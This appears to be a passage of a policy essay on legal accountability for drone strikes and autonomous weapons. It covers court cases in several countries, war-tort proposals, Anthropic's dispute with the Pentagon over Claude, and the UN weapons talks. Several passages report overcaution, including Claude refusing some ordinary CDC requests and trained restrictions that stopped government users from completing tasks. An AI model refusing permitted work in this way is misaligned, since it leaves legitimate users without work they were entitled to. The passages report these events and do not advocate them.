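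Collyer still dismissed the case, because American law offered "no available remedy" even for Anwar's death, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Al Aulaqi et al v Panetta et al*. The families had relied on *Bivens*, a 1971 precedent that lets people sue federal officers for violating their constitutional rights. The Congressional Research Service explains that *Bivens* applies in very limited circumstances, and that judges will not extend it to new situations where "special factors" advise against it. National security was such a factor, so Anwar's family had no remedy in court even if the government had acted unconstitutionally in killing him, a citizen.

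A later case was brought by a man who was still alive, Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria. He said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in 2016 and believed the US government was trying to kill him. Collyer let his case begin, then dismissed it in 2019 because he could not prove his claim without state secrets. In 2021 an appeals court held that he had no standing because he had not plausibly shown that the attacks were American or aimed at him, though the government was withholding the documents that might have shown this.

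### The strike at Khashamir

In August 2012 Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam, preached a sermon against al-Qaeda in the Yemeni village of Khashamir. A few days later three strangers came looking for him. He was afraid of them and asked Waleed bin Ali Jaber, one of the two local policemen, to come with him to meet them. As they talked under a palm tree, four missiles killed all five men. This is the family's account, as given in the D.C. Circuit's *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America* (2017). The relatives believed that the drone crew was targeting the strangers and could have attacked them earlier on an empty road, or had Yemeni troops based about three kilometres away arrest them.

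The Yemeni government paid the families the equivalent of about $55,000. A Yemeni security official later offered $100,000 in American currency and said it came from the United States, but withdrew the statement when a relative asked for it in writing.

The relatives sued for a declaration that the strike had been unlawful. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to consider the claim. It applied a rule it had set in a case about an American missile attack on a Sudanese medicine factory (D.C. Circuit, 2010), which lets judges decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether an attack was wise. The relatives argued that the strike was not urgently needed and that there was no evidence the strangers were legitimate targets. The court treated both arguments as challenges to the wisdom of the attack. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case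 that November.

In practice, it is hard to separate the legality of a strike from its wisdom. Distinction and proportionality are rules of law, but nobody can apply them without asking who the target was and what the attackers knew. If a judge may not ask, only the government's own lawyers can apply those rules to a strike. Loeb (2017), in *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim*, accepts that the court followed its precedents but thinks it was wrong to refuse a statutory claim under the Torture Victim Protection Act. The relatives would probably have lost anyway, since the trial judge had found that the Act does not allow suits against American officials.

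American judges review the detention of suspected terrorists at Guantánamo Bay. The D.C. Circuit has explained that the Constitution gives courts a role in detention but no comparable role in missile strikes. Even if this is correct constitutional law, it means the government must defend a suspect's detention in court but not a missile strike that kills him.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a separate one explaining why the result troubled her. She thought the rule made sense for a rare response to a single threat but was "wholly inadequate" for a procedure the government would repeat hundreds or thousands of times. She doubted that anyone else would supervise it. The executive's internal boards often lacked members and worked in secret, and she suspected them of protecting agencies. "Congressional oversight is a joke", she wrote, because the committees were too large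 and leaked information.

Brown's criticism of Congress was too sweeping, since the Senate intelligence committee's staff had by then spent years watching videos of CIA strikes. But her opinion exposes a weakness in the doctrine, because she applied it while saying that the elected branches were not providing the supervision it assumes.

### Documents that judges forced out

Reporters and campaigners had more success suing for documents. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a government record and sue if an agency refuses, so a newspaper does not have to show that a strike injured it.

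The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for the Justice Department's legal opinions on killing al-Awlaki. In January 2013 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that officials could call the killing lawful in public and keep their reasons secret, though she complained of the "Alice-in-Wonderland nature" of her own conclusion. A month later a paper summarising those reasons leaked, and the department then released it officially. In April 2014 a federal appeals court in New York held that the government could no longer withhold legal analysis that it had already largely disclosed.

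The memorandum became public that June. Justice Department lawyers had written it in July 2010, arguing that a law against killing Americans abroad did not cover a lawful act of war, that Congress's 2001 authorisation applied to al-Awlaki, and that the Constitution permitted the killing if he posed an imminent threat and capture was not feasible. The court let the government black out the intelligence about him, so readers could assess the legal test but not whether al-Awlaki met it.

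In a separate ACLU case in 2013, the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records on drone strikes, although the agency later persuaded judges to let it withhold the records. The ACLU also obtained the Obama administration's rules for approving strikes outside war zones. The bin Ali Jaber family cited these rules in their own case, but the D.C. Circuit said that judges did not gain the power to enforce rules just because presidents had set them for themselves.

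These victories depended heavily on officials' public statements. The government had to disclose the memorandum because it had defended the killing in speeches and then released a summary. An administration that stays silent has a better chance of keeping its reasons secret. The memorandum came out almost three years after al-Awlaki's death, though still in time for public debate about the next case.

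### Israel's tests for targeted killing

Israel's Supreme Court ruled on targeted killing in December 2006, in a case brought by human rights groups. Israel's standing rules did not require the petitioners to prove that they were targets. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, rejected the government's argument that judges should stay out of the matter. He also declined to say that such killings are always lawful or always unlawful.

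Under the judgment, a member of a terrorist group is a civilian who loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Barak read "direct part" broadly, to include planning attacks or sending others to carry them out. Before attacking, the army must have reliable, well-checked information about the person's identity and activities. It must arrest the suspect instead if it can do so without too much danger to soldiers or bystanders. If it attacks, the expected harm to civilians must not be disproportionate. Afterwards there must be a thorough and independent investigation, with compensation for innocent victims in suitable cases.

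The court told commanders in advance what they had to establish and required someone else to check later, so it did not have to second-guess them during an operation. This approach answers the American objection that judges have no workable standards for such decisions.

The effect on practice is harder to determine, though targeted killings continued. In 2008 the government appointed a commission to examine the 2002 bombing of a house in Gaza City, which had killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh and at least 13 civilians. The commission reported in 2011, almost nine years after the strike, that the harm had been disproportionate in hindsight but that nobody had committed a crime. Critics doubted its independence because its members were a retired Supreme Court judge and former security officials.

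In November 2008 the newspaper Haaretz published evidence from secret army documents that commanders had approved killing men in the West Bank whom soldiers might have been able to arrest. The attorney general said that the army had complied with the judgment. Outsiders learned how the army applied the court's clear rule only because Anat Kamm, a former soldier, had broken the law by copying the documents, for which she went to prison.

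### The Ramstein litigation

In 2014 the bin Ali Jaber family also sued in Germany over the strike at Khashamir. They asked a court in Cologne to make the German government stop the use of Ramstein, an American air base in the south-west of the country, for such strikes. Pilots in the United States steer drones over Yemen through a satellite relay station at Ramstein because the curvature of the Earth prevents a direct link.

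The Cologne court dismissed the case in 2015, finding the government's view of the law reasonable. An appeals court in Münster examined the case much more closely and, in a 139-page judgment of March 2019, found strong signs that some American strikes in Yemen had been unlawful (Talmon, 2021, *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*). The United States treated its fight against al-Qaeda and associated groups as one potentially worldwide war, so it might be attacking people who had no fighting role in Yemen. The judges also rejected the argument that a general danger of terrorism amounts to an imminent attack. They ordered the government to satisfy itself that the Americans were using Ramstein lawfully and, if necessary, to press them to do so, but did not order it to close the relay.

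The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in November 2020. It held that Germany had to act only if there was a regular pattern of actual violations, and that serious doubts were not enough. It added that the government had met its duty anyway by consulting the Americans and obtaining assurances. Talmon thinks the ruling made such cases practically impossible to win, since the Americans hold the evidence.

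Two of the relatives then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled against them on 15 July 2025 but accepted that Germany can owe protection to foreigners abroad against the acts of another state. According to *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026), this duty requires a sufficient connection to the German state and a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules that protect life.

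The relay station seemed able to meet the first condition, because it was built for these missions and the German defence ministry had raised no objection to it. The case failed on the second. The judges found the American view of who counts as a fighter legally defensible, and so found it defensible for the German government to accept it. According to Ermert's *Ramstein landmark ruling*, a high number of civilian deaths could not by itself establish a systematic violation. Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025) shows that the court left open whether American assurances would have been enough if Germany had owed a duty.

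The new test is easier to meet than the 2020 test in one respect, because claimants no longer have to prove that systematic violations have already happened. They need strong evidence of a danger, which can come from human rights groups. But judges will defer to the ally's reading of the law and to their own government's opinion of that reading. Judges should decide what the law is, even though a country that depends on its allies has good reason not to let every court overrule its diplomacy. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticises the court for missing the chance to make the duty enforceable.

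The judgment allowed the relay at Ramstein to go on carrying the drones' signals. The first attempt to use the new duty elsewhere also failed. In February 2026 the court refused to take up a complaint from a man in Gaza about German exports of tank parts to Israel. Israeli attacks had killed his wife and infant daughter. ECCHR, a Berlin legal organisation, had supported both cases. According to its *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* (2026), the duty to protect does not usually entitle an individual to any particular measure. One of ECCHR's lawyers argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026) that the judges treated the existence of export rules as proof that the rules protect people.

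### Why criminal law fits autonomous weapons badly

Criminal courts try individuals and generally need proof of a guilty state of mind. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in American aircraft to bomb two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike killed scores of people, many of them civilians. Prosecutors closed the case because Klein had believed only insurgents were there, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld that decision in *Not prosecuting a Colonel and a Master Sergeant of the Bundeswehr* (2015).

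Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes. A commander is liable if he had effective control over the offenders, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Malik and colleagues point out that international courts disagree about how much he must have known. In the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected negligence as a basis for guilt and required that a commander have information that put him on notice. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter on military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known" of the crimes.

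Neither standard fits an autonomous weapon well. The doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a missile cannot form criminal intent. The commander also decides before the weapon picks its target, and the weapon may then act too quickly to warn him. The table applies this to the radar-hunting missile from earlier sections.

| What happens | Who is likely to be criminally liable |
|---|---|
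| A commander launches the missile at a radar in order to kill the civilians around it | The commander, as with any other weapon |
| An officer removes the limits on where it may search, and it kills civilians | The officer, if he meant this or knew it was likely; the commander, if he knew or had reason to know and did nothing |
| A commander knows that it has twice attacked airport radars and launches it near an airport | Unclear: it depends on how likely he thought another mistake was, and on which court tries him |
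| The manufacturer hid failed tests | Possibly its staff, for fraud or manslaughter under national law |
| A fault that careful testing missed sends it into an airport | Probably nobody |

*Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) argues that responsibility normally stays with the commander, because a human still decides to deploy the weapon and sets its limits. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that it is unfair to blame officers for decisions they did not control. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens reply that a senior officer could sign a "blank check", accepting in advance the blame for whatever the weapon does, and that the armed forces should not use the weapon if nobody will sign.

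The blank check would be a good rule for dismissals, since an officer who expects to lose his post will ask harder questions about the tests, but a bad one for prison sentences, because it would punish a person for a fault he could not have found. Royakkers and Olsthoorn themselves doubt that commanders should answer for malfunctions. They mention a robotic gun in South Africa that fired out of control in 2007 and killed nine soldiers. In such a case, perhaps nobody deserves prison.

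### Making states pay

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a different remedy in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the law requires compensation. A state would be liable when its autonomous weapon seriously violated the laws of war, even if nobody had intended or foreseen the violation. Many legal systems treat dangerous activities such as blasting this way. A state can afford to pay, and liability would give it a reason to prevent accidents. It is also well placed to do so because it chooses the weapon and sees the tests.

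One objection to war torts is that international law already holds states responsible for what their armed forces do. Malik and colleagues note that this is so whether a soldier or software carried out the attack. But the claim normally belongs to the victims' government, which may not want to make it. Yemen's government had agreed to the American strikes, so it was unlikely to demand compensation for the one at Khashamir. War torts would help victims' families in such cases only if the families could bring claims themselves.

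Compensation now depends largely on the attacker's goodwill. The family hit by the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021 had received no payment more than seven months later, according to Shamsi (2022), in *Answers to Questions for the Record of The Senate Judiciary Committee*. Shamsi, an ACLU lawyer who represented them, said their most urgent wish was to leave Afghanistan. Money would not have met that need, but a right to compensation would at least have obliged the government to deal with them.

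Critics also fear that a rich state would treat the payments as a running cost. Paying $100,000 for each of the 153 civilian deaths the Pentagon acknowledged for 2025 would total $15.3 million, about a fifth of the estimated annual cost of its civilian protection work. That is too little to deter a government that wants to fight. The payments might be more useful for the official finding of what went wrong that each would require, which engineers and legislators could use.

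If governments were liable only for harm from autonomous weapons, a commander might choose a crewed bomber that was more likely to kill civilians because his government would not have to pay for those deaths. Crootof avoided this problem in a 2022 article by extending liability to all weapons, and to civilian harm from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. That makes the scheme fairer but much more expensive, so governments have even less reason to agree to it. Some people also worry that payments would replace prosecutions, although the proposal would not prevent a state from doing both.

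Courts can review whether a state had enough information to justify an attack. In November 2022 a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for bombing a residential compound at Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007. The court put the burden of proof on the state, which held the records, and the state could not show that it had had enough information to treat the compound as a military target.

Congress could create a similar right without waiting for a treaty, by allowing claims against the government for deaths abroad. If the law made the government pay for any civilian its weapons killed, a judge would not have to decide whether the attack was wise, the question that ended the bin Ali Jaber case. Relatives would still have to prove that the weapon was American and that the dead were civilians, and they might need evidence for both that the government calls a state secret.

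## Whether suppliers and their employees can set limits

Relatives who sue over a strike seldom have the evidence they need, but the companies that build military software know how it works and where it fails. These companies can refuse to supply it, and their employees can refuse to work on it. Google employees did so in 2018, and in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for two purposes. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers both times.

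### The Google protest of 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles in the footage. The company said the software was only for "non-offensive" uses and people would review whatever it flagged. When the contract became public in March 2018, employees objected that better analysis of drone video could help crews choose whom to kill. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned.

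That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, although Google would still work with the armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity and training. The protesters were in a strong position because the contract was worth little to Google and its engineers could easily find other jobs.

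Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir and other firms did the work, and the project grew into the targeting system that US forces used against Iran in 2026. NATO has also bought a version, according to Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026).

In February 2025, Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance less than seven years after making them, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI. Five months later, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Google's employees had less influence by then. The company had dismissed dozens of them in April 2024 after protests against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

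### What a supplier can see and stop

A supplier can forbid certain uses in a contract or usage policy, build technical restrictions into the product, or withdraw it. How well these methods work depends largely on where the product runs.

| What the military receives | What the supplier can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, such as a drone or missile | Little after delivery, apart from repairs and reported faults | New orders, spare parts, maintenance and updates |
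| A model on computers that the supplier runs | Potentially every request, if the contract allows it | Single requests or the whole service, almost at once |
| A model copied onto a closed military network | Only what the customer chooses to share | Future versions, and tasks that it has trained the model to refuse |

A contract can forbid any particular use, but the supplier cannot object to a breach it does not know about. Even a company that hosts the service may have promised not to look at its customers' data. In August 2025, reporters revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had not known and could not read a customer's content to find out. It investigated using its own business records and cut off some of the unit's services in September, but the unit had reportedly moved the data by then.

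Anthropic could see even less of what the Pentagon did with Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the company's later lawsuits, Anthropic handed over a finished model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested and installed it. Afterwards, the company could not read the military's requests, change the model or switch it off. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its contractual ban on autonomous warfare.

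Restrictions that a supplier trains into a model still apply when the model runs on a closed network. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to resolve the problem. But training in restrictions would be a poor way to prevent autonomous attacks, because a model that ranks buildings by military value may receive no information about whether an analyst will review the list or a drone will attack the first building on it.

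### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for them was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

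In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defence Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, though a better model might be. It objected to surveillance partly because, it argued, AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that existing statutes do not address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

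Mistrust grew after US forces reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, that month. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic asked how the military was using the model, which led officials to fear that the company might try to restrict them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the California court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

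Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. This is the Pentagon's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations, because commanders can plan around a written limit, but an officer who has to call the company during an attack is asking for its permission.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence. The second threat implied that Claude was too important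 to lose, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a supply-chain risk.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed a few days later, under two laws meant to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems.

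### OpenAI's replacement contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses and claims that they contain more safeguards than any earlier contract for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It forbids using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". This adds little to the existing rules, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to control each attack. If senior officials approved a weapon that chose its own targets, the clause would apparently not stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model to direct it.

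OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a looser policy adopted later would not apply. The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the directive's date, but the clause about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

The technical terms look stronger. OpenAI provides the model only through the cloud, keeps control of its safety software, and can update its filters for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearance work alongside the government. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which the contract does not cover. A drone that loses its radio link would need an installed model, but a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a hundred drones. The other safeguards would have to prevent that.

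OpenAI obtained surveillance terms close to those Anthropic had wanted. A clause added on 2 March prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are somewhat open to interpretation, and OpenAI's main remedy for a breach is to end the contract.

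The Pentagon's acceptance of these terms is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, though it had no technical means to do so. OpenAI says it runs and updates the safety software around its model, so it has more power to interfere than Anthropic had.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March. It needed two cases because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws directly to the D.C. Circuit.

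On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access installed models, and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin found no evidence for this. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She held that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but could not order every contractor to boycott Anthropic.

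On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision applies a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had admitted to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users from completing tasks. He added that the argument over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

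Part of the majority's concern would apply to any AI company. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If unpredictability justifies excluding Anthropic, it would also be a reason to exclude OpenAI. The difference between the companies was that Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms.

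The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but under Lin's ruling it may not punish those contractors for their other dealings with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request. It was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

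### Who should decide

Hegseth's strongest argument was that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not a company's board. A company's principles may also change with its management or its commercial interests, as Google's did. A supplier with good intentions can still endanger soldiers if its product will not perform a lawful task during a battle.

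Wei and Shu describe the problem as one of "decision sovereignty", a state's ability to keep control of its own military decisions when it depends on commercial software. They point out that a supplier can reduce this control without meaning harm, for instance through an update that makes a model more cautious. They recommend that armed forces treat models as replaceable parts and keep the rules, records and final approvals in systems the state runs.

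Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company claimed only the right not to provide certain services. The freedom to refuse work is ordinary, and it matters more when the work involves killing. Even Thayer (2026), who supported the government in the Washington case, agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product on which operations depend.

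A supplier may also know better than its customer when a product is likely to fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave, and that it was not second-guessing the department's operations. A missile maker that says its guidance system fails in heavy rain is not usurping the commander's authority. Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons was similar, although a customer may reasonably ask to see the test results. Its position on surveillance was more political, because it held that the law was inadequate. Correcting a bad law is Congress's job, but citizens and companies do not have to help exploit it in the meantime.

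The term "any lawful use" is also less democratic than it sounds. Courts seldom review the use of force, so a supplier that accepts the term is mostly trusting the executive branch's own lawyers to decide what is lawful.

Anthropic was entitled to refuse, and the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but the attempt to ruin the company's other business is much harder to defend. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen, but by then an injunction had blocked most of the measures for months. A smaller supplier might not survive long enough to win in court. CCIA, a computer industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk. That uncertainty may lead a company to keep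 quiet about a fault in its product.

### What the refusals changed

Neither Google's refusal nor Anthropic's is known to have stopped a military practice. The military continued to analyze drone video with software after Google withdrew. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic refused, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

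The Pentagon did change suppliers. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing a supplier whose model the military had used since 2024 therefore took about seven months, too short a time to give a single company much bargaining power.

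The dispute had some indirect effects. OpenAI added its surveillance clause within days, while the dispute was front-page news, and several senators introduced bills on military AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. Such solidarity could matter more than one company's refusal. If every leading AI company had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or build its own. OpenAI says several companies broadly share its objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a company that insists on these limits alone loses the contract to one that doesn't.

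A supplier that nobody can quickly replace can change what happens in a war. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with explosive boats that it controlled remotely through Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea, and the attack failed, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson. Musk said he did not want the company to be complicit in a major act of war. A businessman made this decision, and Ukrainian voters had no say in it. Hegseth's objection is therefore strongest in the cases where suppliers have the most influence.

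Suppliers' knowledge is easier to use legitimately than their power to refuse. Congress could require AI companies to disclose known faults in their products to the Pentagon's testers and to its own committees, and forbid officials to punish them for doing so. The people who can lawfully restrict a weapon would then have this evidence before the military used it, and the companies would not need a veto.

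## What international bodies can require and verify

Limits on several countries' armed forces need an international agreement, because a company's refusal to supply a weapon binds only that company and an act of Congress binds only the United States. Independent experts working for the United Nations (UN) have questioned governments about drone strikes since 2002, and diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014. Neither group can yet make a government open its records.

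### The special rapporteurs

A UN special rapporteur is an unpaid expert who examines one subject for the Human Rights Council. Rapporteurs can write to governments, ask to visit and publish what they find, but no government has to answer them. After an American drone killed six men in Yemen in November 2002, the rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, Asma Jahangir, asked the US government to explain. It replied that military operations against al-Qaeda were outside her mandate.

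Her successor, Philip Alston, published a study of targeted killings in 2010. He asked governments to disclose the law they relied on, how they chose targets, how they protected civilians and how many they had killed. The Obama administration later answered some of these questions in speeches, in its rules for approving strikes and in the casualty total it published in 2016. Reporters, campaigners and members of Congress were also pressing for this information, so it is hard to know how much of the disclosure was due to Alston.

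Ben Emmerson, the rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, opened an inquiry into drone strikes in 2013. Pakistan told him it had recorded at least 330 strikes since 2004 and at least 400 civilian deaths. Britain confirmed that one of its drone strikes, in Afghanistan in 2011, had killed four civilians. The United States did not give him its own count for its covert strikes, and he called the CIA's involvement an "almost insurmountable obstacle to transparency". Soon after he reported Pakistan's figures, its defence ministry announced that strikes since 2008 had killed only 67 civilians. The different periods probably explain only part of the gap, and Emmerson could ask for an explanation but had no power to require one.

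In 2014 Emmerson described about thirty strikes in which he had plausible reports of civilian deaths, and asked the governments responsible to account for each. This was better than asking for an overall total, because investigators can check an answer about a particular strike against witness accounts and debris. The Human Rights Council then passed a resolution urging governments to be open about drone strikes and investigate them. The United States, Britain and France voted against it. The resolution gave nobody the power to obtain records of the strikes.

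In April 2013 Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, asked every country to suspend the development and use of lethal autonomous robots until governments had agreed on rules. Few armies had such weapons at the time. No major military power complied, but that November governments agreed to discuss the subject in Geneva.

### The expert group's work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, and each member chooses which to join. The members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and campaigners hope to repeat that precedent. But the members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

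Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and that the members then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons. Its last mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) document, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore write what a treaty might contain without anyone agreeing to have one.

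Procedural decisions also require consensus, which gave Russia more chances to cause delay. At the members' annual meeting in 2023, Russia held up the rules of procedure for more than a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The next year, Russia would accept the rules only with restrictions on observers, so the whole meeting took place informally, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

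The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve would apparently fall outside this definition, as it falls outside the Pentagon's.

By August 2026 the draft prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It also contained specific measures for human judgement and control, and required testing in realistic and varied conditions. These provisions appear in *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Under the first provision, a commander would not be allowed to launch a radar-hunting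 missile into a province if they could not tell what it would find there.

Everyone had to accept every paragraph, so the easiest way to reach agreement was to delete text. At the March session, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to the peace organisation WILPF. The group adopted its report on 4 September, the chair told a later meeting (United Nations, 2026, transcript). In another United Nations (2026) transcript, he explained that some delegations had refused to accept the word "shall", which signals a legal duty. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to its statement in a third United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

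### What the governments and the Red Cross want

The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argues that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reports that both countries objected to describing human control as a critical issue in an earlier round of talks.

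The rules of distinction and proportionality apply to a missile that picks its own target, as Russia says, but they do not specify how long the missile may search, over how large an area, or what its user must know before using it. A voluntary text could set those limits and requirements, and countries that would never sign a treaty might accept it, but they could abandon it whenever it became inconvenient.

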